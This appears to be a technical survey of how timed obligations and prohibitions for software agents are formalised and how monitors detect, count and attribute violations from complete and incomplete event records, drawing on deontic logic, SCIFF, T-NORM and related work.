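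For some laws, no finite history is enough to reach a final verdict. The standard example is "every request is eventually answered". After any finite history, the law will be kept if someone answers all the outstanding requests and nobody makes another, but broken if someone makes one more request that nobody ever answers.

Adding a deadline, such as "every request is answered within an hour", makes violations observable. The law as a whole still can't be fulfilled while further requests are possible, but within an hour of each request, an observer can tell whether the law was kept for that request. The same is true of Law B and its readings.

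The three verdicts depend on which continuations count, much as the Anderson-Kanger reduction depends on which worlds count as possible. Suppose the logging service is certain to stay down until 10:00. The duty from the 09:10:00 reading is violated at once if we count only continuations that can still happen, but it is undecided until 09:11:00 if we count every logically possible one. In *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, Broersen (2006) moves earlier work on deadlines into a logic where he can discuss what is settled and whether "ought" implies "can". Waiting until the deadline is safer for a monitor because forecasts of outages are often wrong.

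Another response is to exclude laws that require something to happen at some unspecified time in the future. In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015) allow only laws about the present state or the next step, so a program can check each step separately. In their example, a rescue robot that enters a room must send a message to the other agents before it leaves. To express this in the permitted form, they add a marker for "waiting", which stays true until the robot sends the message, and forbid the robot to leave while the marker is true. A robot that stays in the room forever without sending anything breaks none of these laws, so they express only the safety part of what the rescuers presumably want.

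Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also distinguish weak compliance, where an agent may abort to avoid a violation, from strong compliance, which they evaluate over infinite histories. An agent that shuts down 59 seconds after reading the dataset would avoid a violation if evaluation ended at shutdown. Under the interval definition, evaluation continues after the shutdown, so the agent is in violation one second later.

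For plans that end, Shams and colleagues avoid undecided laws by assuming that every deadline falls before the end of the plan. They mention the alternative of counting all undecided laws as fulfilled, or all as violated. Either choice would be wrong for one kind of law, because an undecided obligation has not yet been fulfilled and an undecided prohibition has not yet been violated.

### Doing something once and keeping something up

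Governatori and colleagues distinguish achievement obligations, which require at least one event, from maintenance obligations, which require a condition to hold throughout an interval. The obligations so far have been achievement obligations. Paying an invoice within 30 days is another example. Keeping a bank balance positive for 30 days after opening the account is a maintenance obligation, so an overdraft on day 20 violates it at once, and a deposit on day 21 doesn't undo the violation.

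Governatori and colleagues observe that prohibitions form a large class of maintenance obligations, because an agent must avoid the bad state at every moment. *Deon+* (Alberti, Gavanelli and Lamma, 2012) lets both obligations and prohibitions apply either to some time or to all times. This yields a fourth kind of law, which forbids a condition from lasting for a whole interval, such as "no agent may keep the dataset open for the entire hour".

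| Law | What can settle it early | Result at the end otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Log the access at least once | first log entry: fulfilled | violated |
| Keep the balance positive throughout | first overdraft: violated | fulfilled |
| Never delete a record | first deletion: violated | fulfilled |
| Do not keep the dataset open throughout | first closure: fulfilled | violated |

The ban on keeping the dataset open follows the same pattern as the duty to log, and the duty to keep a positive balance the same pattern as Law A. A designer can't tell from the operator alone when a violation can appear, and also has to ask whether one moment is enough to break the law or enough to satisfy it.

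Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, explains that formalising these laws with the standard operators of temporal logic, "always" for maintenance and "eventually" for achievement, can turn them back into hard constraints. If the law about the balance is simply the statement "the balance is always positive", a rule that begins "if an agent violates this law" could never apply.

Permissions cause a further problem. Governatori imagines a privacy act that forbids an organisation to collect personal information without a court order, and forbids it to collect medical information unless it is permitted to collect personal information. If prohibition means "always not", then permission, its dual, means "eventually", so "the organisation may collect personal information" becomes "the organisation collects personal information at some time". An organisation that collects personal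 information illegally makes this sentence true, which lifts the ban on collecting medical information.

Governatori concludes that temporal logic might not be suitable for real norms. His argument is strong against using temporal operators as deontic operators, but weaker against using time to define compliance. This is because a specification can state that a law is in force separately from which histories comply with it, as the interval definitions do.

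### After the deadline

An agent that misses a deadline may or may not still have to act. *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) is among the papers that combine deontic logic with branching-time temporal logic to define what it means to miss a deadline. Governatori and colleagues object that such work typically hasn't addressed what happens next. A customer who misses the date for an invoice still owes the money, but a baker who misses the wedding no longer has to deliver the cake, because the guests have no use for it.

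In their logic, the difference comes from the rule that creates the duty. The duty to pay starts with the invoice and lasts until payment. The deadline triggers a violation if the duty is still in force on day 31. The duty to deliver the cake lasts only from the order to the wedding. Maintenance obligations always end at the deadline, which is by definition when the agent no longer has to maintain the condition.

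Law B does not specify whether the duty persists or lapses after the 60-second deadline. It should probably persist, because a late log entry is still useful to an auditor. If it lapsed, an agent that missed the deadline would have no remaining reason under the law to write the entry.

*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) addresses the same question for violations in general. An obligation is perdurant if it continues after a violation and non-perdurant if the violation ends it. Law A clearly has to be perdurant, or an agent that deleted one record would be free to delete the rest. The paper also calls an obligation preemptive if an agent can fulfil it before it comes into force. If Law B were preemptive, an entry at 09:09:50 could cover a reading at 09:10:00. This would help careful agents that log before they read, but an auditor would have to tolerate entries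 for readings that never took place.

Permissions can also have deadlines. Governatori and colleagues describe a bank that lets customers have a negative balance for at most 30 consecutive days. The rule is worded as a permission, but a customer who is still overdrawn on the 31st day is in violation, because the usual duty to keep a positive balance returns when the permission runs out.

### Counting violations

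Suppose the entry for the 09:10:00 reading finally appears at 09:13:30. The number of violations depends on how the designer wrote Law B.

| Version of Law B | Violations | When they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Log once, and the duty lapses at the deadline | 1 | 09:11:00 |
| Log once, and the duty persists | 1 | 09:11:00 |
| Log once, with a new 60-second deadline after each missed one | 3 | 09:11:00, 09:12:00, 09:13:00 |
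| Keep the log complete from 09:11:00 onwards, counted by the second | 150 | every second until the entry appears |

If the fine were $10 per violation, the agent's owner would pay $10 under the first version and $1,500 under the last. The first two versions give the same number of violations, but under the second the agent still has a duty to log after 09:11:00.

A weakness of counting violations by instants is that the total depends on the unit of time. Under Governatori and colleagues' rule for maintenance obligations, a violation occurs at each time when the obligation is in force and the condition fails. Their example account is overdrawn from day 20 to day 30, which makes 11 violations if time advances in days and 264 if it advances in hours. Counting each unbroken period of overdraft as one violation avoids this. A legislator who wants to penalize longer overdrafts more heavily can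 base the fine on their length.

Counting events is more natural for Law A. If a script deletes 500 user records within one second, counting by event gives 500 violations and counting by second gives one. The three-valued verdict stays at "violated" after the first deletion, so, like a labelled violation constant, it doesn't distinguish between the deletions. Dell'Anna and colleagues let a norm persist only until an agent obeys it, violates it or reaches its deadline. Under that rule, only the first deletion would violate a ban that comes into force once. To count all 500, a monitor needs a separate instance of the ban for each record.

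One action can fulfil several instances of the same duty. Suppose an agent reads the dataset at 09:10:00 and again at 09:10:30, then writes one log entry at 09:10:50. In the model of Shams and colleagues, each reading would have its own instance of the duty, but the single entry falls within both intervals and fulfils both duties. If each reading needs its own entry, the law has to require an entry that identifies that particular reading.

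*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) holds that a violation occurs under particular circumstances rather than at a particular time. It criticises a definition under which a violation takes place at any time after the deadline when the agent has still not acted. The criticism has some merit, since that definition could yield a new violation at every later moment. But the paper's own system labels each violation of its tax rules with the year concerned, and without that label it could not tell two unpaid years apart. Dating each violation once, at the deadline, avoids the repeated violations and still allows separate ones to be counted.

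Governatori treats a violation that the agent has compensated for as still legal, though less ideal than no violation. Under his condition, a history is legal if the agent always complies, or if it violates the law at some time and carries out the compensation then or later. If restoring the record is the compensation for breaking Law A, the agent could always still restore it after a deletion, so a monitor can never conclude that the agent has failed to comply. This turns the law from a safety property into a liveness property. One restoration is also enough for any number of deletions, because the condition requires only one violation and one compensation. A law that requires an agent to restore each deleted record within 24 hours avoids both problems.

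### How timing removes a conflict

The conflict between a ban on deletions and a duty to delete on request can disappear once both laws have times. Suppose that a customer asks a company at 09:00 to delete their record. One law forbids deleting it until noon because of the audit, and another requires an agent to delete it by 18:00:

> F[09:00, 12:00)Delete
>
> O[09:00, 18:00)Delete

An agent that deletes the record at 14:00 complies with both laws. No priority rule is needed, and neither is an exception to the other.

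Shams and colleagues count an obligation and a prohibition as conflicting if they require and forbid the same action in overlapping intervals. The audit ban and the duty to delete overlap for three hours, so they conflict under this definition, even though an agent can obey both by waiting until the afternoon. A duty to do something once conflicts with a ban only if the ban covers the whole interval in which the agent could fulfil the duty. If the duty is to keep something up, any overlap is a conflict, because a single forbidden moment makes full compliance impossible.

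Checking laws two at a time can also miss a conflict. If a second ban forbids deleting the record from noon to 18:00, each ban alone leaves the agent part of the day to delete it. Together they leave no time, so the agent will violate at least one of the three laws whatever it does.

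## How a monitor finds violations in a complete record

A monitor is a procedure that reads the record, the part of the history available to it, and reports whether each law is violated, fulfilled or still undecided. We assume for now that the record contains every relevant event, with the right time and the name of the agent involved. The monitor then needs no access to the agents' code or plans. Alberti's *A Computational Logic-based System for Specification and Verification of Agent Interaction* relies on this for systems that anyone's program can join. Proving in advance that an agent will always comply requires knowing how it works inside, which its owner may not reveal. Checking its recorded actions doesn't require this knowledge, but shows only that the agent has complied so far.

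### The monitoring cycle

For a law such as Law B, the monitor repeats four steps:

1. It compares each new event with the law's triggering condition.
2. If they match, it opens an instance of the law and stores the triggering event, the deadline and the bearer, meaning the agent that has the duty.
3. It compares later events with the open instances. A matching event fulfils an obligation or violates a prohibition.
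4. If the deadline arrives first, it closes the instance with the opposite verdict.

Law A has no triggering event and no deadline. The monitor opens one instance that covers every agent at the start, and reports each deletion as a separate violation. The following log involves two agents, 1 and 2.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | monitoring starts | Law A's instance opens |
| 09:10:00 | agent 1 reads the dataset | instance B1 opens: bearer agent 1, deadline 09:11:00 |
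| 09:10:20 | agent 2 reads the dataset | instance B2 opens: bearer agent 2, deadline 09:11:20 |
| 09:10:45 | agent 1 logs its access | B1 closes as fulfilled |
| 09:11:05 | agent 2 deletes a user record | agent 2 has violated Law A, whose instance stays open |
| 09:11:20 | none | B2 closes as violated by agent 2 |
| 09:12:00 | agent 2 logs its access | B2 remains violated |

Agent 1's log entry at 09:10:45 also falls within the minute that agent 2 has for its entry. The monitor therefore has to check that the agent who made an entry is the bearer of the obligation. If it looked only for some log entry before each deadline, it would mark both instances as fulfilled and miss agent 2's violation.

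No event arrives at 09:11:20, so a monitor that runs only when an event arrives would not detect the violation of Law B until 09:12:00. If no further event arrived, it would never detect the violation. The monitor therefore needs a clock that runs it at each deadline. It needs no clock for Law A, because the deletion itself is the violation.

### Expectations in SCIFF

SCIFF is a language for writing such laws, together with a procedure that checks a history against them. Alberti and colleagues developed it in SOCS, a European research project on societies of agents. It uses abduction, a form of reasoning that starts from known facts and looks for hypotheses that fit them. In SCIFF, the known facts are the recorded events and the hypotheses are expectations about what agents should do. There are three basic expressions:

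- H(p, t) means that event p happened at time t.
- E(p, t), a positive expectation, means that p is expected to happen at t. It represents an obligation.
- EN(p, t), a negative expectation, means that p is expected not to happen at t. It represents a prohibition.

Permission is the negation of a negative expectation, ¬EN(p, t), and ¬E(p, t) is permission to leave p undone.

Laws are rules that lead from events to expectations. Let x be an agent, r a particular reading of the dataset and k a user record. Laws A and B could then be written as follows, with time in seconds:

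> Law A: H(join(x), t) → EN(delete(x, k), u) ∧ u ≥ t
>
> Law B: H(read(x, r), t) → E(log(x, r), u) ∧ t ≤ u < t + 60

A rule in the original version of SCIFF must have an event or an expectation as its condition, so Law A here takes effect when an agent joins the system. Under SCIFF's convention for variables, u stands for every later time in Law A and at least one time within the minute in Law B.

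Given a history, the procedure looks for a set of expectations that meets three groups of conditions:

- **Rules.** The history, the expectations and any background facts together make every rule true. After a reading, for example, the set must contain an expectation of a log entry.
- **Consistency.** The set never contains both E(p) and EN(p), both E(p) and ¬E(p), or both EN(p) and ¬EN(p).
- **Fulfilment.** If the set contains E(p), then p happened. If it contains EN(p), then p did not happen.

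In the consistency and fulfilment conditions, p includes the time of the event. SCIFF's rule against having both E(p) and EN(p) is its version of the no-conflict axiom in standard deontic logic (SDL), but it applies only when both refer to an event at the same time. The earlier audit ban is therefore consistent in SCIFF with the duty to delete a record by 18:00, as the procedure can choose 14:00 for the expected deletion.

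Alberti and colleagues check in a separate step whether expectations are fulfilled, after finding a set that meets the other conditions, so an expectation can remain in the set even though an agent has violated it. They also consider making fulfilment part of the rules by adding E(p) → H(p) and EN(p) → ¬H(p). This would turn the laws back into hard constraints, because required events would have to happen and forbidden ones could not.

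In *Dischargeable Obligations in the SCIFF framework*, Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues instead include fulfilment in the definition of an acceptable answer. If a history violates a law, no acceptable answer exists and the search fails. This is enough to decide whether a whole history complies, but a monitor has to continue after the first violation and report which law was violated. The implementation in Alberti's thesis suits that task better because it stores pending, fulfilled and violated expectations separately.

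### The seller's offer

The main example in the original paper is a rule for electronic sales. Whenever a seller makes an offer, the potential buyer must accept or refuse it within a time τ. If the offer comes at time T, the rule has this form:

> H(offer, T) → (E(accept, u) ∧ u ≤ T + τ) ∨ (E(refuse, u) ∧ u ≤ T + τ)

Suppose a seller offers a scooter for 1,500 at time 0 and τ is 10. The procedure considers two sets of expectations, one with an acceptance by time 10 and one with a refusal by time 10. If the buyer refuses at time 6, the second set is fulfilled, so the history complies even though the first set is unfulfilled. Each message carries the identifier of its dialogue, so a refusal in another dialogue does not count as an answer to this offer.

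When an event could match a positive expectation, SCIFF splits the search in two. In one branch, the event fulfils the expectation. In the other, the expectation stays pending in case a later event matches. The history complies if at least one branch succeeds.

If the buyer has not answered by time 4, the expectations are still pending. To conclude that no answer came, SCIFF has to close the history, which means assuming that no further event will occur. Every pending positive expectation then counts as violated, and every negative expectation without a matching event counts as fulfilled.

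In one case in *Dischargeable Obligations*, an event a happens at time 5, and a rule requires an event b less than 10 units later. SCIFF adds an expectation of b before time 15. The source of events then stops without producing b, so the history is closed and the expectation is violated. In the steps given, SCIFF detects the violation when the history is closed, not when time 15 arrives. If someone closed the example log only at midnight, a monitor working this way would report the 09:11:20 violation of B2 almost 15 hours late.

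If a complete record arrives in time order, a monitor can avoid the delay by treating the history up to the current time as final. Once the clock reaches 09:11:20, no event with an earlier time can still arrive, so the monitor can be certain that the log entry is missing. The assumption of a complete record matters most here, because the monitor could not distinguish a lost entry from one that agent 2 never wrote.

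An obligation can also end without being fulfilled or violated. If a court declares a contract void, for instance, the parties no longer have to perform it. Alberti and colleagues handle this by marking an expectation as discharged while keeping it in the set. If a later ruling finds that the contract was valid after all, the expectation applies again. They use this to formalise a part of the Japanese Civil Code that lets people withdraw declarations of intention they made because of fraud or duress.

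SCIFF extends the programming language Prolog and can express any computation, so a check might never finish. *Verifiable agent interaction in abductive logic programming* (Alberti, Gavanelli and Lamma, 2008) presents results on the procedure's termination, soundness and completeness, but a guarantee of termination can hold only for restricted sets of rules. Laws A and B are simple enough that checks against them should finish.

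### How expectations differ from acceptable worlds

Alberti and colleagues call the mapping from O and F to E and EN natural, but note that the two pairs have different foundations. SDL defines obligation through acceptable worlds, while SCIFF looks for expectations that fit a history. In the 2006 journal version, Alberti and colleagues support the mapping by showing a similarity between the two semantics, but grant that expectations and deontic operators can be quite different philosophically.

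SDL and SCIFF differ most clearly on alternatives, such as accepting or refusing an offer. In SDL, the buyer's duty is normally written as O(accept ∨ refuse). SCIFF cannot put "or" inside an expectation, so it uses E(accept) ∨ E(refuse), which resembles O(accept) ∨ O(refuse). Alberti and colleagues show that the two SDL formulas are not equivalent. Suppose there are two acceptable worlds, and the buyer only accepts in one and only refuses in the other. The buyer does one or the other in both worlds, so O(accept ∨ refuse) is true. But neither act occurs in both worlds, so O(accept) ∨ O(refuse) is false.

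The buyer complies by giving either answer in time, so the mismatch does not affect the verdict on the history, but it does affect a report on what the buyer failed to do. If the buyer does not answer in time, one possible set contains an unfulfilled expectation of an acceptance and the other contains an unfulfilled expectation of a refusal. Counting both would give two violations, although the buyer broke one rule once.

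### Laws without the two labels

Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, do without the labels "obligation" and "prohibition". In their model, T-NORM, the designer states directly which events lead to fulfilment and which to violation. One of their examples is a traffic rule for Milan, which in outline looks like this:

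When a vehicle enters the restricted area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., its owner incurs a duty to pay 6 euros for that entry within 24 hours. The owner violates the duty if the deadline passes without payment, and otherwise fulfils it.

A prohibition has the same structure, but with the two verdicts swapped. In another example, a person who tests positive for Covid-19 must not leave home for 15 days. Leaving during that period violates the prohibition, and reaching the end without leaving fulfils it.

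Fornara and colleagues give a fixed procedure for translating each law into three "if ... then" rules: one opens an instance, one handles the regulated action and one handles the missed deadline. When new events arrive, a reasoning program first works out what else they imply, and the rules then update the verdicts. The two stages are separate because the reasoning program does not treat missing information as false. It can infer that playing an audio file is a way of using it, but it can't infer from the lack of a recorded payment that nobody paid. The rule for missed deadlines supplies that conclusion. Fornara and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on their examples, after translating the laws by hand.

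Inferences between actions save the designer work. If purging an account implies deleting a user record, a purge violates Law A without a separate law about purges. Permissions also extend to more specific actions, so permission to transfer a product covers selling it and giving it away. In SDL, by contrast, permission to transfer does not imply permission to sell, but permission to sell implies permission to transfer, because selling is a kind of transfer.

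T-NORM treats permissions as exceptions to prohibitions, and exemptions as exceptions to obligations. For example, nobody has to pay when an ambulance enters central Milan. A fire suspends the rule about staying at home after a positive test, even though the fire is neither the test nor the act of leaving. The designer writes exceptions separately from the law, so nobody has to change the law while agents may be using it to make decisions.

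Fornara and colleagues also argue that a timed prohibition can't be expressed as an obligation to refrain, because one instance of an action fulfils an obligation, whereas refraining once does not fulfil a prohibition. This is a good objection to systems in which every obligation is a duty to do something once. It does not refute the equivalence in SDL, where the obligation requires every event in the period to be something other than the forbidden one.

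Dropping the labels helps a monitor. The earlier comparison of logging with keeping a positive balance showed that O alone does not determine whether one event settles a law, or whether that event fulfils or violates it. In T-NORM, the designer must specify both. A law that forbids keeping a dataset open for a whole hour needs no new operator, because the designer can make closing the dataset count as fulfilment and the end of the hour as violation.

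Writing out verdicts by hand also leaves more room for error. If a designer writes "fulfils" instead of "violates" in Law A, the monitor will count every deletion as compliance. With the label F, the software can assign the verdict. Labels also make it easier to search a rulebook for conflicts before using it. Fornara and colleagues leave such checks outside their model's aims, although the model can reveal inconsistencies while it runs. For a large rulebook, a sensible compromise would be to keep O and F for ordinary laws, have the software generate their verdicts, and let designers write out verdicts only for unusual cases.

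### Who committed the violation

A forbidden event is usually some agent's action. The log entry for the deletion at 09:11:05 names agent 2, so the monitor can attribute the violation of Law A from that entry alone. When a required event is missing, no agent has performed it, so nothing in the record at 09:11:20 names one. The monitor attributes the violation of Law B to agent 2 only because Law B assigns the duty to the agent that read the dataset.

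If the law were "every reading must be logged within 60 seconds", the monitor could detect the same violation but not attribute it, because the duty might belong to the reader, the logging service or a supervisor. Some laws assign a duty to someone other than the agent whose act triggered it. In the formal version of the Milan rule, the owner has to pay even if someone else was driving, and a payment by anyone fulfils the owner's duty. Generally, though, Fornara and colleagues require the regulated action to have an actor who is also the bearer, and leave cases such as actions by minors for later work.

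Even a named bearer may depend on another agent's help. In *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023) study two agents, 0 and 1, that act in steps. An action succeeds only if both agents attempt it in the same step, as when two robots lift a package together. The following table shows whom they blame when a law addressed to agent 0 about an action a is broken.

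| Law | Both attempt a | Only agent 0 does | Only agent 1 does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | nobody | agent 1 | agent 0 | agent 0 |
| Prohibition | agent 0 | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| Permission | nobody | agent 1 | nobody | nobody |

An agent's blame is passive if it failed to attempt an action and active if it attempted a forbidden one. Permission here is a right that the other agent must not obstruct, so it can be violated, unlike ordinary permission.

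In an example from Kharraz and colleagues, robot 0 detects a package and must lift it, with a second chance if the first lift fails. At the second chance, robot 0 is to blame if it does not try, and robot 1 is to blame if robot 0 tries but robot 1 again declines to help. When there are two duties, both robots can be at fault, because robot 0 may neglect one while robot 1 refuses to help with the other. Nobody is to blame if the laws conflict so that no action could satisfy them. Kharraz and colleagues also keep a score of the violations each agent caused that were later repaired. They define blame only in terms of causation, leaving out intention and moral responsibility.

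For Law B, this would distinguish an agent that never tries to log its access from one whose attempt fails because the logging service is down. The record would have to include failed attempts as well as successful entries. The model would need an extension to cover the 60 seconds, because it evaluates each basic law in a single step. The verdict when neither party acts is also debatable. Kharraz and colleagues reason that once agent 0 makes no attempt, agent 1 no longer has to cooperate. But an agent that knows the service is down would then take all the blame for not trying, and could shift the blame to the service by making a pointless attempt.

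Other bad outcomes result from several acts, none of which is harmful alone. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of three factories that must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die only if all three dump on the same day. Shi and Naumov's laws are lists of banned actions. They call a law useful if the fish survive whenever everyone obeys it, and gap-free if at least one factory is responsible whenever the fish die.

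A factory is legally responsible if it did something banned. If nobody broke the law, a factory is counterfactually responsible when it had a lawful action that would have saved the fish as long as the others obeyed the law.

| Banned actions | Responsible if all dump on day 1 | On day 2 | On day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a on day 1, b on day 2, c on day 3 | a, legally | b, legally | c, legally |
| a on day 1, b on day 2 | a, legally | b, legally | a, b and c, counterfactually |
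| a on day 1 | a, legally | b and c, counterfactually | b and c, counterfactually |
| none | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The first three laws in the table are gap-free, but only the first is useful. If all three factories dump on day 3 under the second law, any of them could have saved the fish by dumping earlier: a on day 2, when b may not; b on day 1, when a may not; and c on either day. Shi and Naumov name only c in this case, but their definition covers all three. Under the third law, b or c could have saved the fish by dumping on day 1, when a may not. The weaker laws leave the factories more freedom to coordinate, but they require more than a monitor of violations can provide. If the fish die on day 3 under the third law, the record contains no violation, and finding the responsible factories requires knowing which other actions were open to them.

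Shi and Naumov look for laws with as few bans as possible. A useful law has to ban at least one action in every combination that kills the fish. Finding the shortest such law is equivalent to the well-known problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every link in a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two points. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Shi and Naumov prove that shortening a useful or gap-free law as far as possible is also NP-hard, even when all agents act simultaneously and only once.

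Checking a proposed law is much easier. Efficient algorithms can decide whether it is useful or gap-free, and whether some of its bans could be dropped without losing that property. They can also find a law with at most n times the minimum number of bans, where n is the number of agents. For useful laws, guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven assumption in complexity theory, is true. With three factories, if three bans would be enough, the algorithm may return as many as nine, which would ban every dumping action.

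## What a monitor can conclude from an incomplete record

Most records have gaps, because a network drops messages, a disk fills up, or an agent works in a system that the monitor can't see. If the recorder misses a deletion, the monitor overlooks a violation of Law A. If the recorder misses a log entry, the monitor reports a violation of Law B that never took place. Recording an event that never happened reverses these errors, so the monitor reports a false violation of Law A or overlooks a real violation of Law B.

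| Error in the record | Effect on a prohibition | Effect on an obligation |
|---|---|---|
| An event happened but is missing | hides a violation | makes compliance look like a violation |
| An event is present but never happened | makes compliance look like a violation | hides a violation |

The monitor's record is separate from the log entries that Law B requires, so one of those entries can be missing from it.

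This example uses made-up figures. Each law has 1,000 cases, of which 5% are violations. A case of Law A is one agent's working day, with at most one deletion, and a case of Law B is one reading of the dataset. The recorder captures every reading, misses 10% of deletions and log entries, and never records an event that didn't happen.

| | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual violations | 50 | 50 |
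| Violations reported | 45 | 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 100% | 34% |
| Violations among the cases cleared | 5 of 955 | 0 of 855 |

Under Law A, the recorder records 45 of the 50 deletions, and every alarm is correct. Under Law B, the monitor flags all 50 agents that wrote no entry. It also flags 95 of the 950 agents that did write one, because the recorder lost their entries. Only about a third of the 145 alarms are therefore correct, but every agent the monitor clears has complied.

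Under Law B, the share of alarms that are correct is v / (v + (1 − v)m), where v is the share of cases that are violations and m is the share of events the recorder misses. For a given m, alarms become less reliable as agents behave better. If 1% of cases were violations and the recorder missed 10% of events, about 9% of alarms would be correct. With 5% violations, at least 90% of alarms are correct only if the recorder misses no more than about 0.6% of events.

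Now suppose the recorder records every event but also logs a false one in 2% of the cases where none occurred. The monitor then raises 69 alarms under Law A, 19 of them false. Under Law B, it raises 49 alarms, all correct, but misses the fiftieth violation because of a false entry.

The operator alone doesn't determine whether a gap in the record makes the monitor miss a violation or report a false one. That also depends on whether the verdict relies on an event being present or absent. If the recorder misses a reading of the dataset, the monitor never opens an instance of Law B, so it overlooks any violation. "Read only after approval" is a prohibition, but if the approval is missing from the record, a lawful reading looks forbidden.

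### The closed-world assumption

To report a violation of Law B, a monitor has to infer from a missing entry that the agent never wrote one. This inference relies on what Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the closed-world assumption, under which a simple positive statement about particular things is false if the database does not imply it. A monitor that makes this assumption concludes that an event missing from the record did not happen. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, the event may still have happened.

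Reiter's example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. Listing all the connections that don't exist would be impractical, because false statements usually far outnumber true ones.

Only one of the two example laws needs this assumption to establish a violation. For a deletion, the argument is:

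1. The record contains a deletion by agent 2.
2. Events in the record happened.
3. Therefore agent 2 has violated Law A.

For a missed log entry, it is:

1. The record contains a reading by agent 2 at 09:10:20.
2. It contains no log entry by agent 2 in the next 60 seconds.
3. Events in the record happened, and events not in the record did not.
4. Therefore agent 2 has violated Law B.

The second argument fails without the closed-world assumption. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains that plain facts and simple "if ... then" rules never imply that a statement is false. For fulfilment, the need for the assumption is reversed: one log entry shows that an agent has fulfilled Law B, but the monitor needs the closed-world assumption to confirm that nobody deleted a record during the morning audit.

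Reiter stressed that the assumption presumes total knowledge of the subject, but he thought it was justified in most applications. An airline decides which flights it runs, so a missing flight in its own timetable is good evidence that the flight doesn't exist. A monitor that collects events over a network doesn't decide which events happen, so it can't rely on a missing entry in the same way. A designer can get closer to the airline's position by rewriting Law B to require that an entry appear in the official log within 60 seconds. A missing entry is then itself a violation, but this means an agent breaks the law even when it sends a message that gets lost on the way to the log.

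The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose two agents share an account, and the record shows only that agent 1 or agent 2 deleted a file. The record doesn't imply that agent 1 did it, so under the assumption agent 1 did not. By the same reasoning, agent 2 did not do it either, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that a consistent database avoids this problem if each of its statements, written as a list of alternatives, contains at most one positive alternative. An ordinary list of events meets this condition.

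A monitor can apply the assumption to only part of the record. If the recorder sends a signal every second, a gap in the signals reveals an outage, and the monitor can leave undecided any duties that fell due during the outage. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* presents an algorithm for logs that are incomplete and grow over time. In each round, the algorithm checks as much of a policy as the current log allows and returns the rest as a smaller policy. The paper's policy language can express every clause about transmitting information in the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs health data in the United States.

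A monitor can also reason about what might be missing. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) applies abduction, the form of reasoning behind SCIFF, to incomplete logs of business processes. For Law B, a monitor could suppose that the recorder lost an entry and report that the agent complied if that is true. Supposing lost entries doesn't help an agent under Law A, because adding events to a history can't remove a deletion from it.

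### Late entries, clocks and self-kept records

Suppose an agent reads the dataset at 09:10:00 and logs the access at 09:10:40, but the message about the entry reaches the monitor at 09:12:00. A monitor that closed the instance at 09:11:00 will already have reported a violation that did not happen. If messages never take longer than five minutes, the monitor can avoid this error by waiting until 09:16:00. If the network can lose messages, no wait is long enough to rule it out. For Law A, a late message delays the alarm but doesn't make it wrong.

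*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitoring method for channels that can delay or lose messages. Earlier methods of this kind could handle only laws built from fixed true-or-false statements. This one also handles time limits and data values, which a monitor needs to match a log entry to a particular reading.

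Inaccurate clocks cause errors at the edges of an interval. Suppose the dataset server stamps the reading, the logging service stamps the entry, and each clock can be wrong by up to two seconds in either direction. The measured gap can then be wrong by up to four seconds. An agent has certainly met the 60-second limit if the measured gap is below 56 seconds, and has certainly missed it if the gap is 64 seconds or more. Between those values, the monitor can't tell. The audit ban has the same problem with deletions close to noon, but Law A has no time limit, so a wrong clock can't change whether a deletion violates it.

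If agents keep the record themselves, they can also falsify it. To hide a violation of Law A, an agent only has to leave the deletion out, but to hide a violation of Law B, it would have to write a false entry. Evidence about prohibitions should therefore come from a source that the agent doesn't control, such as the storage system. For obligations, a designer can let agents supply the evidence, provided someone checks that it is genuine. In the earlier illustration, asking the 145 flagged agents for a receipt from the logging service would clear the 95 whose entries the recorder lost.

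### Imperfect monitors

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) defines a monitor by the histories it can't tell apart. For each actual history, the monitor has a set of candidates for what happened. It detects a violation if every candidate violates the law, and compliance if every candidate complies. Otherwise it reaches no verdict. As long as the true history is always among the candidates, every violation it detects is real, although it may miss others.

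The earlier verdict "undecided" concerned the future, so an agent's next action or a deadline often settled it. With an incomplete record, the event may already have happened, and waiting might never reveal it. A second monitor can help, because a history remains a candidate only if neither monitor rules it out. In one of Bulling and colleagues' examples, a law requires exactly one of two conditions to hold. A monitor that sees only one condition can never give a verdict, but two monitors that see one each can always give a verdict together.

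When better observation is too expensive, a designer can change the law to fit the monitor. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives the example of a road with a 60 mph limit where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph. The camera can detect speeds above 70 but can't distinguish 60 from 70. The designer can narrow a prohibition on driving at 70 or 80 to cover only 80, or widen an obligation to drive at 60 to allow 60 or 70. The monitor then misses drivers at 70 but never flags anyone who obeyed the original law.

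Each part of a law has to change in a particular direction.

| Part of the law | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | narrower, so the duty arises less often | narrower, so the ban arises less often |
| Conduct | wider, so more conduct fulfils the duty | narrower, so less conduct breaks the ban |
| Deadline | narrower, so fewer situations count as the deadline | wider, so more situations end the ban |

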